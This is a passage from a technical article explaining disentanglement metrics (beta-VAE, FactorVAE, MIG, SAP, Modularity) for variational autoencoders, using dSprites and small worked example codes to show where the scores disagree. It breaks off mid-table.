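# Disentanglement metrics and why they disagree

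## Factors, codes and what a disentanglement score needs

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input, such as an image, before processing it further. Researchers call a representation disentangled when, roughly, different numbers in the list follow different causes of variation in the data. For example, one number might follow an object's size and another its position. A disentanglement metric uses a record of these causes to score how closely the representation matches them. Several metrics have come into use since 2017, and they sometimes rank the same two models differently.

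Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, say that disentangled representations are easier to interpret, lead to fairer predictions and reduce the data needed for later tasks. The last benefit is doubtful, because Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models and found no reliable link between higher disentanglement scores and learning from fewer examples. But such questions are hard to settle while researchers disagree about the scores themselves.

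### Images with recorded causes

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a set of 737,280 black-and-white images, each 64 × 64 pixels, made for this kind of test. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart. The shapes come in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and every combination occurs exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280).

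Shape, scale, rotation and the two positions are the *factors*, known causes of variation whose values are recorded for every image. Colour is formally a sixth factor, but it is always white. The *code* is the vector that a model computes for one image, and a *unit* is one coordinate of that vector. A model with ten units gives each dSprites image a code of ten numbers, and a metric has to measure how they relate to the five factors that vary. Since every combination occurs once, the factors are statistically independent, so knowing the size of a heart doesn't help predict its position.

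Four other datasets recur in the literature. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes whose factors include an object's size and colour and the colour of the wall behind it. Cars3D has rendered cars seen from different angles, and MPI3D has images of a robotic arm. SmallNORB has grey-scale images of 50 toys, each seen from 9 camera heights and 18 directions under 6 kinds of lighting.

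Even in these data sets, the list of factors is partly a choice. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) treats lighting in SmallNORB as noise, and reduces height to "low or high" and direction to "left or right". A unit that followed the lighting perfectly would get no credit for it. All five sets are also simpler than most real data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets have a small number of independent, discrete factors with uniformly distributed values. Real factors can depend on each other, as in Carbonneau and colleagues' example of a collection of fruit photographs, where colour depends on the type of fruit.

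### The variational autoencoder and its mean vector

Most of the models that researchers score in this way are variational autoencoders, and the details matter a little, because they determine what "the code" is. A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. For an image x, the first network (the encoder) outputs two numbers per unit, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The training procedure then draws a value for that unit, z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The second network (the decoder) tries to rebuild the image from the drawn values. Training maximises

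E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z | x) is the distribution from which the procedure draws z, p(z) is a standard normal distribution fixed in advance, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | x) departs from p(z). This penalty is zero only if the encoder outputs the same standard normal distribution for every image, in which case the code holds no information about the image. Reducing the penalty therefore tends to make reconstruction worse. A unit that improves reconstruction by less than the penalty it adds becomes idle, meaning that its mean hardly changes from one image to the next. The beta-VAE, a popular variant, multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1, in the hope of a more disentangled code.

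The drawn vector z changes each time the encoder processes the same image. Researchers normally use the mean vector as the code for later steps, because it stays the same and is the centre of the distribution that the encoder assigns to the image. However, the penalties in these models act on the drawn values, and Locatello and colleagues found that in many of their models the units of the mean vector were much more strongly correlated with one another than those of the drawn vector. A training method can therefore succeed on the drawn vector and do less well on the mean vector, which is the one people use.

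### Why looking was not enough

The older way to judge a code was to look at a latent traversal, the series of images the decoder produces when one unit of an image's code is varied and the others are held fixed. If a heart in the image grows but doesn't otherwise change, that unit encodes scale. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) still described visual inspection as the standard evaluation, and they complained that nobody had made clear what makes one disentangled representation better than another.

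Kim and Mnih grant that traversals are useful for spotting an outright failure, but they object to using them to compare methods. For a fair comparison, a person would have to judge traversals from many reference images, from many training runs that differ only in their random starting point, and from several moments during training. That is too slow and too subjective. For example, 14,000 models with ten units each, as in the study by Locatello and colleagues, would produce about 140,000 strips from a single reference image.

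Numerical scores remove the need to inspect traversals by eye, but the metrics discussed here all compare codes with recorded factor values, which is why synthetic images dominate the field. Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that inspecting traversals was the only workable option for data without such records. Researchers can't rely on the training method instead of checking the codes, because Locatello and colleagues prove that learning disentangled codes from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

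### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Informal definitions of disentanglement differ on what a score should measure. Kim and Mnih ask that a change in one unit correspond to a change in exactly one factor, while Locatello and colleagues start from the converse, that a change in one factor should lead to a change in one unit. Two units that both follow size satisfy only the first definition. A single unit that mixes size with colour violates the first but can satisfy the second. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, also points out the two usages, and argues that the second misses the intuitive notion because it lets several factors share a unit.

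Eastwood and Williams and, independently, Ridgeway and Mozer separated the ideas in nearly the same way. The terms below are Ridgeway and Mozer's.

- *Modularity*: each unit depends on at most one factor.
- *Compactness*: a single unit carries each factor.
- *Explicitness*: a simple predictor can recover the factors' values from the code.

Eastwood and Williams call the first of these disentanglement and the second completeness. Their third criterion, informativeness, is close to explicitness. Their vocabulary keeps causing confusion because "disentanglement" refers to both the whole subject and one property within it.

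Compactness is the contested criterion. Ridgeway and Mozer concede that it makes a code easier to interpret but do not want it in the definition. Their main example is an angle. A single unit that holds the angle itself has to jump at the full turn, so 359° and 1° end up at opposite ends of the scale although the two pictures look almost identical. Two units that hold the sine and the cosine keep neighbouring orientations close together, but a strict test of compactness penalises the code for using both. Rotation in dSprites is such a factor. They also expect a strict compactness requirement to make training harder, since it leaves fewer acceptable solutions for the network to find. The angle example seems to me to hold regardless of the training argument, because some factors do not fit well on a line.

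Whether a code counts as explicit depends on the *probe*, the predictor trained to recover a factor's value from the code. Ridgeway and Mozer use a linear probe. A decision tree or a neural network can recover values that a linear probe cannot, so the same code may be explicit under one probe but not another.

### Five small codes

A simple example without images shows how a code can have some of these properties but not others. It has two independent factors, f1 and f2, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives sixteen equally likely combinations. The table lists five codes for these combinations. An idle unit is one that stays constant.

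| Code | Units | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | f1, f2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicated | f1, f1, f2, f2 | yes | no | yes |
| Merged | 4·f1 + f2, idle | no | yes | f1 yes; f2 only with a flexible probe |
| Rotated | (f1+f2)/√2, (f1−f2)/√2 | no | no | yes |
| Dropped | f1, idle | yes | f1 yes; f2 unclear | f1 only |

The duplicated code is modular but not compact, and the merged code is compact but not modular. The rotated code, which turns the plane of f1 and f2 by 45 degrees, is neither modular nor compact. It is still fully explicit, even for a linear probe, because adding its two units and dividing by √2 recovers f1, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 recovers f2. So explicitness implies neither modularity nor compactness. The dropped code is modular but loses f2 entirely, so modularity does not imply explicitness.

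The merged code's live unit runs from 0 to 15, with a different value for each combination of factors, so no information is missing. Dividing the value by 4 gives f1 as the whole-number quotient and f2 as the remainder. A linear probe with rounding recovers f1 without error but not f2, which climbs from 0 to 3 and falls back to 0 three times as the unit increases. No single unit would let such a probe recover both factors, because rounding to four values cuts the line in three places. Two factors therefore give six cuts and at most seven pieces, too few to separate sixteen combinations. Compactness thus does not imply explicitness for a linear probe.

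A code can be modular and compact without being explicit. Suppose we start from the one-to-one code and relabel each factor's values, so that 0, 1, 2, 3 become 1, 3, 0, 2. Each factor still has its own unit, but the correlation between the old and new values is zero, so the best straight line through them is flat. Ridgeway and Mozer sketch sixteen codes and check each for the three properties. The codes cover all eight combinations of having and lacking them, although the one that is compact and explicit but not modular is explicit for only one of its two factors, much like the merged code here.

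The last row says "unclear" because the answer depends on how compactness is defined. If it requires one unit for every factor, the dropped code fails, since no unit encodes f2. Dittadi requires *at most* one unit per factor, which the code satisfies. Trained models can drop a factor in this way. Dittadi trained some beta-VAEs with β = 4 on images of a robotic set-up containing a cube, and found that they did not encode the cube's rotation. The decoder produced a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, a sort of average over all the rotations.

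### From a table to a number

With two factors, the relations can be seen by inspection, but with ten units and five factors, most metrics need a *factor-unit table*, a matrix that states how strongly each unit depends on each factor. Locatello and colleagues point out that the mutual information gap, SAP, the Modularity score and DCI disentanglement all estimate this table and then reduce it to a single number.

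A common choice for the entries is mutual information. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information between a factor f and a unit u is the amount by which knowing the unit reduces that uncertainty on average,

I(f; u) = H(f) − H(f | u),

where H(f | u) is the entropy that remains once u is known. It is zero if f and u are independent, and equals H(f) if the unit determines the factor.

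In the one-to-one code, the first unit has 2 bits of mutual information with f1 and none with f2. In the rotated code, the first unit encodes the sum f1 + f2. A sum of 0 determines f1 completely, while a sum of 3 is consistent with all four values. Averaged over the possible sums, about 1.34 bits of uncertainty about f1 remain, so the mutual information is about 0.66 bits. By symmetry, the other three entries in the rotated code's table are the same. In the merged code, the live unit has the full 2 bits with each factor, although a linear probe can recover only one of them. Mutual information measures dependence of any form, so a table of it cannot establish explicitness.

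Units in real codes take continuous values, so Ridgeway and Mozer, like Locatello and colleagues, sort each unit's values into 20 bins before counting. Factors also differ in entropy. In dSprites, shape has an entropy of about 1.6 bits, while horizontal and vertical position have 5 bits each. Their raw entries are therefore not comparable, which is why some metrics divide by a factor's entropy or by a unit's largest entry.

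Instead of using mutual information, one can fill the table by training a probe on each single unit and recording how well it predicts each factor, or by training a probe on the whole code and recording how much it relies on each unit. The choice matters even for the merged code, where f1 and f2 have the same mutual information with the live unit but a linear probe on that unit does not predict them equally well. Any table that pairs one unit with one factor at a time can also miss a unit's dependence on a combination of factors. Suppose two independent factors are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a unit equals 1 exactly when they differ. The unit depends on both factors but has zero mutual information with either of them alone.

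The second stage again requires a choice between compactness and modularity. A metric can use the table to compare the strongest unit for each factor with the second strongest, where a large gap indicates compactness. Or it can compare the strongest factor for each unit with the rest, where a large gap indicates modularity. The two comparisons give the same result for the one-to-one code but opposite results for the duplicated code and the merged code.

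The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores do not use this kind of factor-unit table. They rely on intervention, comparing images that share the value of one factor while the others vary to see which units change little. Carbonneau and colleagues consider it an advantage that these scores assume nothing about the form of the relation between factors and code. However, the scores require many varied images for every factor value held fixed, which dSprites provides by construction and a collection of photographs usually does not.

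## Scores that guess which factor was held fixed: beta-VAE and FactorVAE

The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores both measure how often a simple classifier can identify which factor was held fixed while the others varied, based on how much each unit changed.

### The beta-VAE score

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the score and the training method of the same name. The procedure for K factors is as follows.

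1. Choose one factor y at random.
2. Draw a pair of images that share the value of y, with random values for all other factors.
3. Compute the mean vectors of both images and take the absolute difference in each unit, |μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for L pairs and average the L difference vectors. The average is one example for the classifier, and y is its label.
5. Collect many examples, train a linear classifier to predict y, and report its accuracy on new examples.

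For each factor, the linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the average differences and adds a constant, then predicts the factor with the highest total. Higgins and colleagues wanted a classifier too simple to do any disentangling itself. They used differences between codes because these depend less on which images are sampled. Dittadi notes that the fixed factor's value only has to match within a pair. If size is fixed, for example, one pair can show two small hearts and the next a large square and a large ellipse.

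Locatello and colleagues use settings that are now common: 64 pairs per example, 10,000 examples for training the classifier and 5,000 for testing it.

On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues reported 99.2% for a beta-VAE with β = 4 and 61.6% for an ordinary variational autoencoder. Principal component analysis, a linear method that describes images by their directions of greatest variation, got 84.9%. An untrained network with random weights got 44.1%, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing among the classifier's four factors.

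The beta-VAE paper left out shape, so it tested four factors instead of five. It also trained ten networks per method, ran the classifier three times on each, and discarded the worse half of the thirty scores. This was meant to exclude a few training runs that had diverged, but always dropping half the scores also removes ordinary bad results. The published spread of ±0.1 points for the beta-VAE therefore probably understates how much its scores varied.

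### How much the classifier and the sample size matter

Kim and Mnih raised three objections to this score. One is that the score depends on how the classifier is trained. The score of a single trained beta-VAE kept rising as they trained the classifier for more steps. They stopped at 10,000 steps, partly because one evaluation already took about half an hour on a GPU.

*β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the type of classifier matters much less. Averaged over several values of β on dSprites, a linear classifier gave 77.6%, a small neural network 78.8% and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) 80.2%. A second linear classifier from a different software library gave 80.7%. The two linear classifiers therefore differed more from each other than the first did from the neural network, which fits Kim and Mnih's point about training. But these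 differences are small compared with the variation between models, which had a standard deviation of about 13 points.

The number of pairs L had a larger effect. Fil and colleagues tried 16, 64, 128 and 256 pairs. Larger values raised the scores, especially those of principal component analysis, and brought the beta-VAEs' scores closer together, which made it harder to choose between the models. This happens because step 4 averages over the pairs. Going from 16 pairs to 256 cuts the random error in each average to a quarter, so the classifier can detect smaller differences between the factors. A badly mixed code can then get a high score as long as its averages are not exactly the same for every fixed factor. Beta-VAE scores are also difficult to compare when L is not reported.

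Kim and Mnih also object that a linear classifier can combine several units, so a factor spread over many units may be scored as disentangled. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) likewise objects that the classifier can itself undo the mixing. This is only partly right, because the classifier receives absolute differences between codes, which lack the signs it would need to unmix a rotated code in general. It can still add up units that carry the same factor and exploit unequal mixing.

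### Full marks with a factor missing

The most serious objection is that a code can lose a factor entirely and still score 100%. Kim and Mnih show a beta-VAE trained on dSprites in which three units encode horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and no unit encodes orientation. When shape is left out, as in the original experiments, there are four factors (K = 4) and the model gets a perfect score.

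For example, suppose the average difference in each of the three units is 1 when its factor varies and 0 when its factor is fixed.

| Fixed factor | Horizontal unit | Vertical unit | Scale unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical position | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scale | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Orientation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier can give each of the first three factors a total equal to the negative of the difference in that factor's unit, and give orientation a constant total of −½. When horizontal position is fixed, the four totals are 0, −1, −1 and −½, so the classifier picks horizontal position, which has the highest total. When orientation is fixed, the totals are −1, −1, −1 and −½, so it picks orientation. The classifier therefore identifies orientation by elimination, even though the code contains no information about it.

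Elimination works only when a single factor is missing. If scale were missing too, fixing scale and fixing orientation would both give a row of ones, and the classifier could only guess between them. More generally, a code that cleanly captures all but two of K factors can reach an accuracy of (K − 1)/K.

This may explain part of what Fil and colleagues found when they put shape back into the test. At β = 4, the median score fell from 95.2% with four factors to 76.6% with five. The score of a code that lacked both orientation and shape would fall from 100% to 80%. But the absence of those two factors is unlikely to be the full explanation, because when they inspected traversals of models with nearly perfect scores, they judged that generally only two of the five factors were well learnt, and perhaps not even those separately.

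*NashAE* (2022), which proposes a different training method, reports the same failure on a data set with two independent factors. Some models learned a single unit that captured only one of the factors. The classifier could still tell which factor was fixed, from whether that unit varied.

### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih's replacement is named after FactorVAE, the training method in the same paper. It also holds one factor fixed, but it uses a vote instead of a trained classifier.

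1. Choose a factor y at random, and one value for it.
2. Draw L images that all have this value, with random values for the other factors.
3. Compute their mean vectors, and divide each unit by its standard deviation over the whole data set.
4. Find the unit j with the lowest variance across the L images. The pair (j, y) is one vote.
5. After many votes, assign each unit to the factor for which it collected the most. If V(j, k) counts how often unit j had the lowest variance while factor k was fixed, the assigned factor is C(j) = argmaxₖ V(j, k).
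6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to get new pairs, and report how often C(j) equals y.

Without the division in step 3, a unit with a narrow range of values would tend to have the lowest variance no matter which factor was fixed. Locatello and colleagues again used batches of 64 images, with 10,000 votes to make the assignment and 5,000 to test it. Kim and Mnih used batches of 100 images and 800 votes, which took a few seconds. The assignment follows directly from the counts, so there is no optimiser to tune.

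In a trained model, idle units are rarely exactly constant, and step 3 scales their remaining jitter up to a variance of about 1, whichever factor is fixed. Kim and Mnih therefore remove idle units before the vote, and a common rule is to exclude units whose variance over the data is below 0.05. Suppose the idle unit in the dropped code (one unit for f1, one idle) jitters slightly and stays in the vote. When f1 is fixed, the f1 unit has zero variance and is chosen. When f2 is fixed, both units have a scaled variance near 1, and the idle unit is chosen about half the time. The vote then assigns the idle unit to f2, and the code scores about 75% even though it has lost f2 altogether.

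Once idle units are removed, a missing factor always lowers the score. Each unit can stand for only one factor, so a code with m remaining units can identify at most m of the K factors and score at most m/K. The model that ignores orientation has three remaining units for four factors, so it scores at most 75%, compared with 100% on the beta-VAE score.

### Both scores on the five codes

With two factors, random guessing is right 50% of the time. Two independent draws from 0, 1, 2 and 3 differ by 1.25 on average, which determines most of the entries below. The scores apply when each example has enough pairs or images to make sampling error negligible.

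| Code | Average differences, f1 fixed | Average differences, f2 fixed | beta-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0, 1.25 | 1.25, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicated | 0, 0, 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 1.25, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Merged | 1.25, 0 | 5, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Rotated | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88 | 50% | 50% |
| Dropped | 0, 0 | 1.25, 0 | 100% | 50% |

The duplicated code has two units for each factor. When f1 is fixed, both of its copies have zero variance, and it doesn't matter which wins the vote because both belong to f1. Neither score penalizes the extra units.

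In the merged code, the live unit is 4·f1 + f2. Its average difference is 1.25 when f1 is fixed and 5 when f2 is fixed, because f1 moves the unit in steps four times as large as f2 does. The beta-VAE classifier can therefore identify the fixed factor every time with a threshold between these two values, even though one unit carries both factors. The FactorVAE vote records only which unit varied least, not how much it varied. With the idle unit excluded, that is always the live unit, so the vote always picks the same factor and is right half the time.

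The dropped code is the smallest example of the missing-factor failure. A difference of zero means that f1 was fixed, and any other difference means that f2 was. The vote again has only one unit available.

For the rotated code, fixing either factor has exactly the same effect on both units, so no classifier could use these differences to tell which factor was fixed. This is true only when the rotation is exactly 45 degrees. After a smaller rotation, one unit changes less than the other, and both scores return to 100% with large enough samples.

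The FactorVAE score is the better of the two on these codes, since it gives lower values to the merged and dropped codes and does no worse on the others. On trained models, the two scores produce only loosely similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.44 in Kim and Mnih's own check. A high FactorVAE score also doesn't guarantee that a code looks disentangled. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) compares two dSprites models with FactorVAE scores of 0.774 and 0.751. The model with the lower score was clearly more disentangled in the traversals.

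### Varying one factor instead of fixing it

One can also reverse the test. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a forerunner of the beta-VAE score, changed one factor between two otherwise identical images and trained a linear classifier to name that factor. This design still has the missing-factor problem, because a classifier could learn to name the missing factor whenever no unit moves.

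Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Relevance Factor VAE*, combined the reversed design with the majority vote. They varied one factor, fixed all the others, and recorded the unit with the highest variance. On the dSprites images of ellipses, an ordinary variational autoencoder got 97.2% with one factor fixed but 53.2% with one factor varied. A beta-VAE got 75.3% and 70.2%, so which model scored higher depended on the design.

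Kim, Wang and colleagues argue that their score accounts for redundancy, where several units share a factor, and that the fixed-factor score does not. But their score for the duplicated code is again 100%, because varying f1 moves both of its copies and the vote assigns both to f1.

In fact the two designs have to agree for a large class of codes. Suppose that the factors are independent and that each unit is a sum of separate contributions from them,

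u = g₁(f₁) + g₂(f₂) + … + g_K(f_K),

scaled so that its total variance is 1. Let Vₖ be the variance of the contribution gₖ(fₖ). Fixing factor k leaves the unit with a variance of 1 − Vₖ, and varying factor k alone gives it a variance of Vₖ. The unit that varies least in one design is therefore the unit that varies most in the other, apart from sampling error. All five small codes have this additive form, and the reversed score gives them the same values as the FactorVAE score.

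A gap as large as 97% versus 53% must come from something outside this class. One candidate is a unit whose response to one factor depends on the values of the others, such as a unit that follows rotation only when the ellipse is large. Another is noise, since Kim, Wang and colleagues describe computing their scores from sampled vectors rather than mean vectors. A noisy unit can have the highest variance even when the varied factor has no effect on it.

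The two designs correspond to two properties in definitions of disentanglement. A code is *consistent* for a factor if the units assigned to that factor stay constant while the factor is fixed and the others vary. It is *restrictive* if changing the factor, with the others fixed, changes only the units assigned to it. The merged code is restrictive for f1, since changing f1 moves only the live unit, but it is not consistent, since that unit also moves with f2. A code with the three units f1, f2 and f1 + f2 is consistent if we assign the first unit to f1 and the second to f2, but it is not restrictive, because changing f1 also moves the third unit. Neither vote fully tests its property, because each uses only one unit per batch, so the three-unit code scores 100% on both.

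The interventional robustness score, which Suter and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests consistency without a classifier. For a given unit and factor, it holds the factor fixed, changes the other factors, and records the largest resulting shift in the unit's average value. A score of 1 means the unit does not shift. Because the score uses the largest shift rather than the typical one, it is sensitive to rare combinations of factors that hardly affect a variance. But it measures how little a unit that encodes one factor changes when the others do, so a code that drops a factor and encodes the rest cleanly can still do well.

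### What a score of 100% leaves open

The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores both test whether a unit stays constant when its factor is held fixed. They do not test whether the factor's value can be read from the unit. For example, a code could have one unit that is 1 if f1 is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and a second unit that does the same for f2. Each unit keeps only 1 of its factor's 2 bits, because it merges neighbouring values. Both scores are still 100%, because fixing f1 holds the first unit constant and leaves the second free to vary. Relabelling the values of each factor, which can make a linear probe fail entirely, does not lower either score. Neither score measures what Ridgeway and Mozer call explicitness.

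Compactness hardly affects these scores either, so a model can encode one factor in several units with little penalty, and trained models do. The beta-VAE that Higgins and colleagues examined on dSprites used two units for rotation, apparently for the sine and cosine of the angle. If you accept the argument that an angle needs two units, this tolerance is an advantage.

The scores also depend on how the data set describes its factors. Duan and colleagues point out that one can describe colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and that neither description is more correct. If the data set records red, green and blue, fixing the amount of red will generally not keep any hue or saturation unit constant. A model that learned hue and saturation would then score lower, even if it encoded each in its own unit.

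Finally, both scores need many images. With the settings of Locatello and colleagues, the beta-VAE score uses 15,000 examples of 128 images each, or 1.92 million images, and the FactorVAE score uses 960,000. Both numbers exceed the size of dSprites, so images repeat, which is harmless for that dataset. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that the FactorVAE score may be impossible to compute when the data don't cover all combinations of factor values, and that it is unsuitable when the factors depend on one another.

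Continuous factors cause problems even in synthetic data. Kim, Wang and colleagues also used a set of 200,000 rendered teapots with five factors, in which no two images share a recorded value that could be held fixed. They sorted each factor into ten bins and treated each bin as a value. If the teapots are spread evenly over the bins, fixing one factor leaves about 20,000 images to draw from. The reversed score fixes four factors at once, so each of the 10,000 combinations of bins would contain about 20 images, fewer than the 100 that Kim, Wang and colleagues give as their batch size.

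## Scores read from a table of dependence: mutual information gap, SAP and modularity

The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores need batches of images that share a factor's value, which are not available for continuous factors or most photographs. A factor-unit table needs only a sample of images with their codes and recorded factor values. Three common scores each reduce this table to one number. The mutual information gap (MIG) and separated attribute predictability (SAP) compare the units for each factor, so they test compactness. The Modularity score compares the factors for each unit, so it tests modularity.

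### The mutual information gap

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), a three-step score that needs no classifier.

1. Estimate the mutual information between every unit and every factor.
2. For each factor, subtract the second-largest value from the largest.
3. Divide the difference by the factor's entropy, and average over the factors.

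For K factors, this gives

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(fₖ; u₍₁₎) − I(fₖ; u₍₂₎)] / H(fₖ),

where u₍₁₎ and u₍₂₎ are the units with the most and second-most information about fₖ. No unit can have more information about a factor than the factor's entropy, so every term lies between 0 and 1. The division also puts the factors on a common scale.

Chen and colleagues rejected a simpler score, the average of the largest entries alone, for two reasons. First, rotation leaves each unit with some information about several factors. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, every entry is 0.66 bits out of 2, so the simpler score would be 0.33, while the gap is 0. Second, they want the code to be compact, and hold that once one unit models a factor reliably, other units don't need to carry information about it. The duplicated code would get 1 on the simpler score, but its gap is 0.

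Even good models score well below 1. On dSprites, with shape treated as noise, the best beta-VAE that Chen and colleagues trained had a MIG of 0.50, and the best model from their own method, the β-TCVAE, had 0.53. In their plots of units against factors, models with scores near 0 looked extremely entangled, those near 0.3 much less so, and those near 0.5 had units that lined up with single factors.

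These values are low partly because Chen and colleagues use the drawn values z, which include the encoder's noise. Suppose a unit follows horizontal position along a straight line, with a total standard deviation of 1 and noise of 0.1. The unit's mean values for neighbouring positions, of which there are 32, are then about 0.11 apart, so the drawn values overlap and the unit carries only about 3.1 of the 5 bits of information about position. The term for position in the formula is therefore at most 0.63, even if no other unit responds to position.

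Rotation has a further limit, because an ellipse looks the same after a half turn and a square looks the same after a quarter turn. If these symmetries were exact, the image would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about rotation for an ellipse, 2 bits for a square and none for a heart, an average of 1 bit. A unit computed from the image could then capture at most about 4.3 of rotation's 5.3 bits. Chen and colleagues concede that such redundant values may be a drawback of MIG, though they expect them only in simple data sets like dSprites.

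### SAP, the same gap in predictability

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, introduced SAP together with a training method called DIP-VAE. They fill the table by asking how well each single unit predicts each factor. For a continuous factor, the entry is the R² of the best straight line, which equals the squared correlation:

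R² = Cov(u, f)² / (Var(u) · Var(f)).

For a categorical factor, they place one or more thresholds on the unit and record the balanced accuracy, meaning the accuracy averaged over the factor's values. Idle units get an entry of 0. If S(u, f) stands for either kind of entry, the score is

SAP = (1/K) Σₖ [S(u₍₁₎, fₖ) − S(u₍₂₎, fₖ)].

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) groups SAP with MIG because both check whether a single factor affects a single unit. But predictability differs from information. In the relabelled version of the one-to-one code, each unit still determines its factor but has no correlation with it. MIG is therefore 1, while SAP is 0 if its entries are R². If its entries are accuracies, three thresholds separate the four values in any order, and SAP is 0.75.

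The SAP gap is 0.75 rather than 1 because predictions from the second unit, which is independent of the factor, are still right a quarter of the time. For a factor with two equally likely values, predictions from an independent unit are right half the time, so the largest possible gap between live units is 0.5. SAP scores based on accuracy are therefore not comparable with scores based on R², or even with each other when the factors have different numbers of values.

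The predictor also varies between implementations. According to *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Locatello and colleagues replaced the original rule with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest margin between classes, trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 5,000. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) uses a decision tree for categorical factors. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) object that SAP needs one classifier for every pair of unit and discrete factor, which becomes unmanageable for large codes. This matters little for models of dSprites, where ten units and five factors require only 50 small classifiers.

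The main evidence for SAP is a comparison with latent traversals. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues scored a beta-VAE with β = 60 and DIP-VAE-I, one version of their method.

| Model | beta-VAE score | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7% | 0.55 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7% | 0.19 |

The beta-VAE's traversals looked more disentangled than those of DIP-VAE-I, although its decoder produced hazy blobs. SAP matched this visual impression and the beta-VAE score did not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every unit towards 1, which keeps all units active. When a data set has fewer factors than units, the model then has to split factors over several units. SAP penalises this splitting, while the beta-VAE score hardly changes. The comparison favours SAP only if splitting is a fault.

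Kumar and colleagues note that a well-disentangled code can have a low SAP, since two units may both follow one factor and nothing else. They suggest grouping strongly correlated units and scoring the groups, which would raise the duplicated code's score from 0 to 1. They also note that SAP can be high even when one unit captures several factors, though they expect the factors themselves to be correlated in many such cases.

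If the factors are independent, the R² values of one unit with all of them add up to at most 1, so a unit that predicts f1 with an R² of 0.9 can reach at most 0.1 for f2. A SAP score near 1 computed from R² therefore rules out merging when the factors are independent. Mutual information has no such limit, because a unit with enough distinct values can determine every factor completely.

### The Modularity score

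Ridgeway and Mozer also start from a table of mutual information, but they read it in the other direction. Let θᵢ be the largest entry for unit i, and call the corresponding factor its best factor. An ideally modular unit would have θᵢ for that factor and zero for the rest. The unit's score is one minus its normalised squared deviation from this ideal:

Mᵢ = 1 − Σ I(uᵢ; fₖ)² / (θᵢ² · (K − 1)),

where the sum runs over all factors except the best one. The score is 1 if the unit has information about a single factor, and 0 if it has equally much about every factor. The Modularity score of the code is the average of Mᵢ over its units.

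The formula is lenient when there are many factors, because it divides by K − 1. Suppose a unit has the same amount of information about two factors and none about the others. It scores 0 if there are two factors, 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 if there are five, and about 0.89 if there are ten. Squaring makes the formula more lenient still. With five factors, a unit that has half as much information about the second factor as about the first scores 0.94. A Modularity score of 0.9 may therefore make a representation seem more modular than it is.

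Unlike MIG, the modularity score does not adjust for the factors' entropies. For example, a unit for dSprites could have 96 distinct values, one for each combination of shape and horizontal position. It would determine both factors, but its mutual information would be only 1.6 bits with shape, compared with 5 bits with position. The squared ratio is about 0.10. Dividing by four, the number of factors other than position, and subtracting the result from one gives a score of about 0.97. A factor with few values can therefore share a unit with a position and barely lower the score.

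Ridgeway and Mozer point out that the average does not show whether the code represents every factor, so they report it with an explicitness score. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression on the whole code to separate that value from the others. They then record the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random example with that value than to a random one without it. The average of these areas is about 0.83 for the one-to-one code, since a linear classifier separates the end values 0 and 3 perfectly but not the middle values. For the dropped code it falls to 0.67, because every classifier for f2 performs at chance. On images of video-game characters with seven factors, Ridgeway and Mozer found that raising β in a beta-VAE improved the Modularity score but lowered explicitness.

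### The five codes again

The table applies the three scores to the small codes with two independent four-valued factors. The accuracy column uses three thresholds and assigns 0 to idle units. Modularity excludes idle units because their largest entry is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

| Code | MIG | SAP with R² | SAP with accuracy | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
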